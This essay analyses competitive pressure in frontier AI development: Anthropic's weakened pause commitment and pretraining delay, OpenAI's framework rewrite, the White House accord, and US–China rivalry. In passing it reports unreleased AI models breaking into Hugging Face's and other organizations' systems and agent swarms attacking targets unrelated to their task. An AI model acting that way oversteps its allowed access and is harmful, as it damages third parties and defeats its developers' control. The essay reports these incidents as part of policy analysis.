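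Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful than its safety procedures could handle. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a third version without this commitment. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that promises by a single company made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

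Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI could replace a company's entire research staff, every developer should be able to show that even thieves backed by a powerful state would be unlikely to steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, but it does not promise to meet that standard. It will try to follow the stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

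Anthropic weakened a written commitment and named competition as a reason. Yet it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". The expectation of falling behind was apparently enough to prompt the change. Other explanations are possible. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in advance which tests would show that a model had become too dangerous, so an automatic trigger for a pause would have been hard to operate even without rivals. A pause had also become much more expensive as the company's revenue grew.

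The new policy resembles the conditional strategy in the repeated version of RAND's game, which can keep both sides careful if each can see what the other does. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind likewise warned that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Such a strategy can also leave every company waiting, because none has to act until the others do.

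In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called its framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The rules fell behind the models, perhaps because the company rushed or because progress surprised it.

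### Whether competition makes companies cut corners

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued in a 2025 essay for RAND that competition was already making companies cut corners on safety. Reports about OpenAI fit this claim. The Decoder notes that OpenAI published its 2025 framework soon after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings, and that some months later the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

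OpenAI's framework combines automated tests with slower studies by experts, and automation may have shortened reviews without making them worse. It would help to know how many dangerous flaws reviewers missed before and after the change, or whether reviews were shortest when a rival was about to release something.

The ignored warnings are stronger evidence of carelessness, but they don't establish the motive, because managers can ignore warnings even when they have no competitor. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' concerns about the cold, although nobody else was about to launch a shuttle.

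Some of Brundage's fellow contributors disagree with him about the dangers of a race. Kreps prefers a fast approach to AGI, and Vaynman and Volpe expect uncertainty to make states cautious. But they write mainly about states and largely do not address his claim about companies.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that commercial competition can cause a "race to the bottom" but believes that companies can also compete to be safe. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

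This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It should work best for practices that job applicants and customers can see, such as published risk reports. Applicants and customers cannot easily see how many days a company spent testing a model or how its executives responded to a warning. Competition could therefore improve the visible parts of safety while damaging the rest.

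In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research. The signatories know their industry well, but they chose to sign and may not be typical. Their statement is good evidence that employees perceive the pressure, but weaker evidence of how often it determines what their companies do.

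### Anthropic's delay

Competition still leaves AI companies some choice about how fast they move. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown that a swarm of agents could attack targets unrelated to its task. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

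On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him denying that any incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

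Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

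The two figures differ so much because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and use what they learn when pretraining starts. Similarly, in Gan's model, a laboratory that cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. It does less research at first but has more computers in the later stages. The delay may therefore postpone Anthropic's product release by six weeks but slow its underlying research very little.

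Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The table shows how much such waits would postpone three milestones. Lifland's figures are medians with high uncertainty.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
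|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The last row comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement between the estimates is not independent confirmation. The effects are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

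In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would be needed once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would delay progress by at most 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the danger.

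Anthropic may also have had other reasons to call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that in September the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A common slowdown could help the leader stay in first place, and a reputation for safety might attract customers and investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement. The rise could have had many causes, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

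These motives don't explain everything, since Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The decision shows that a leading company has some room to slow down, but how much it would give up to do so is still unknown. Anthropic would provide much stronger evidence of its willingness if it extended the delay even after a rival overtook it. Its restraint might also achieve little, because in Gan's model, when one laboratory slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

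### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump ordered the federal government the same day to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Basu reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

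The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan therefore predicts that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before. Audits could reduce the danger by making companies take more care at a given speed.

Gan's prediction may underestimate the effect of the outside evaluators, because each laboratory in the model chooses one speed and keeps to it, whatever it learns about the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can sustain a slower pace if they find out quickly when a rival breaks an agreement. Evaluators could supply that information, but the companies would first need to agree on a pace.

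That day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A listing would have exposed OpenAI to more pressure for quick profits, so postponing it may have been a real precaution. It may also have been a way to avoid selling shares during a scandal.

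### American policy

The American government describes AI as a race more openly than most companies do. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan recommends lighter regulation, faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI to allies and wider use of AI in the armed forces.

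It is hard to know how many of these policies the government adopted because of China. Companies wanted lighter regulation and faster permits anyway, and an administration friendly to business might have offered them without a rival. Export controls on AI chips are better evidence of rivalry, because they cost American companies sales. Yet in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But the government probably would not have allowed them if it were convinced that a lead of a few months would decide the military balance.

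The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is more direct evidence of haste. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wanted the armed forces to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment. The strategy sets a target but does not show how quickly military units adopted new models.

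In 2026 the U.S. government also held back American AI companies. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats these arrangements as licensing in practice.

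The US government kept two leading models off the market for 19 days, which suggests that officials will give up some speed when a model seems dangerous enough. Politics may explain part of the decision about Anthropic, since Amodei is unpopular among Trump's supporters, but it would not explain the request to OpenAI. According to Amodei, the White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that winning the race is not its only concern.

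### Several Chinese races

American arguments for haste often assume that China is trying to reach AGI first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description, as it aims for adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These are targets for diffusion, the kind of race Ding expects to matter most.

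If China mainly wants to use AI widely, the United States has less reason to rush to build AGI. Having the best model a few months before China would not stop Chinese factories from adopting cheaper ones. Fear of falling behind in adoption would be a reason to deploy AI quickly, but would not justify skipping safety tests on the most advanced models.

China could still have a secret program that its published policy does not mention, and Chinese developers may be racing in other ways only because they lack chips. Today it would be hard to tell whether they are unwilling to race for AGI or unable to. One way to tell would be to see how they use additional chips. If they used most of them to serve customers, that would suggest they prefer diffusion, whereas larger training runs would give American officials more reason to worry if they took up most of the chips.

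### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that China was the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, and that its government was autocratic and already operated a high-tech surveillance state. With more capable AI, such a government might suppress opposition more completely and use its lead to coerce other countries. His concern about concentrated power also extends to AI companies, which he counted as the next source of danger.

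The Chinese government can use AI to watch its citizens whether it is six months ahead of other countries or six months behind, so an American lead would do little to protect them. A Chinese lead would matter much more for China's power over other countries.

But nobody has shown how a better model would let a country dominate others. China would have to turn the model into weapons or economic strength before its rivals caught up, overcome their countermeasures and nuclear weapons, and then turn military superiority into political control. Fearon and Weisiger doubt several of these steps. Without a convincing account of them, a government cannot judge how much extra accident risk to accept for another month's lead.

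Despite this objection, a Chinese lead could be harmful. AI that improved itself quickly might give its owner options that no strategist has thought of, and even a smaller advantage could help China in a crisis over Taiwan. The objection also applies to Chinese fears of American domination, so each government may be hurrying to prevent domination that the other could not achieve.

Fear of China limits how much of a slowdown Amodei will accept. He puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, less than the year or two of delay he thinks would greatly reduce the danger. To get that much time, the United States would have to slow China as well as use up its own lead, either by agreement or through export controls, and he supports both.

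Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. Neither he nor Amodei would let China win. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs and whether to stop before negotiating.

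### Economic and military motives

Company executives decide when most frontier models are trained and released, and their companies get their money mainly from customers and investors. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if OpenAI had received the whole amount in one year, it would have equaled about 1.5 percent of its 2025 revenue. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion, 150 times the contract's maximum. By contrast, the American government paid for the whole atomic bomb project, kept it secret and was the only customer.

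Military organizations also get these models later than businesses and consumers do. The Pentagon's ambitious target is to deploy a model within 30 days of its public release. If military demand were setting the pace, the armed forces would more likely have the best models first. They may have secret early access to some systems, but most known military deployment started with commercial products.

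Companies also hurry when no military rival is involved. Google declared its "code red" in response to a chatbot from another American company. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers if China had no AI industry. Profit therefore explains most of the haste in releasing products better than war does.

Companies invoke military and geopolitical rivalry when they want something from the government. In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. The argument may be sincere, but permission to train on this material would also save OpenAI a great deal of money. If a company cites China only when doing so supports its commercial interests, that is little evidence of a military motive. Amodei's support for export controls is somewhat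 better evidence, since Anthropic might otherwise sell more to Chinese customers, but the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Military rivalry may affect AI development more than contracts and release dates show. A government that fears China may decline to regulate companies already racing for profit, and may speed up permits for their data centers. Either step would hasten development without the government paying for it. Investors may also value AI companies more highly because they expect governments to need them later. Most of the pressure to develop and deploy AI quickly seems to come from economic motives, while military rivalry makes governments less willing to restrain companies.

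The armed forces are the main exception, because Hegseth's strategy gives them a military reason to deploy AI before they fully trust it. Military motives could also matter more in development if governments started paying for the largest training runs or reserving the best models for their own use.
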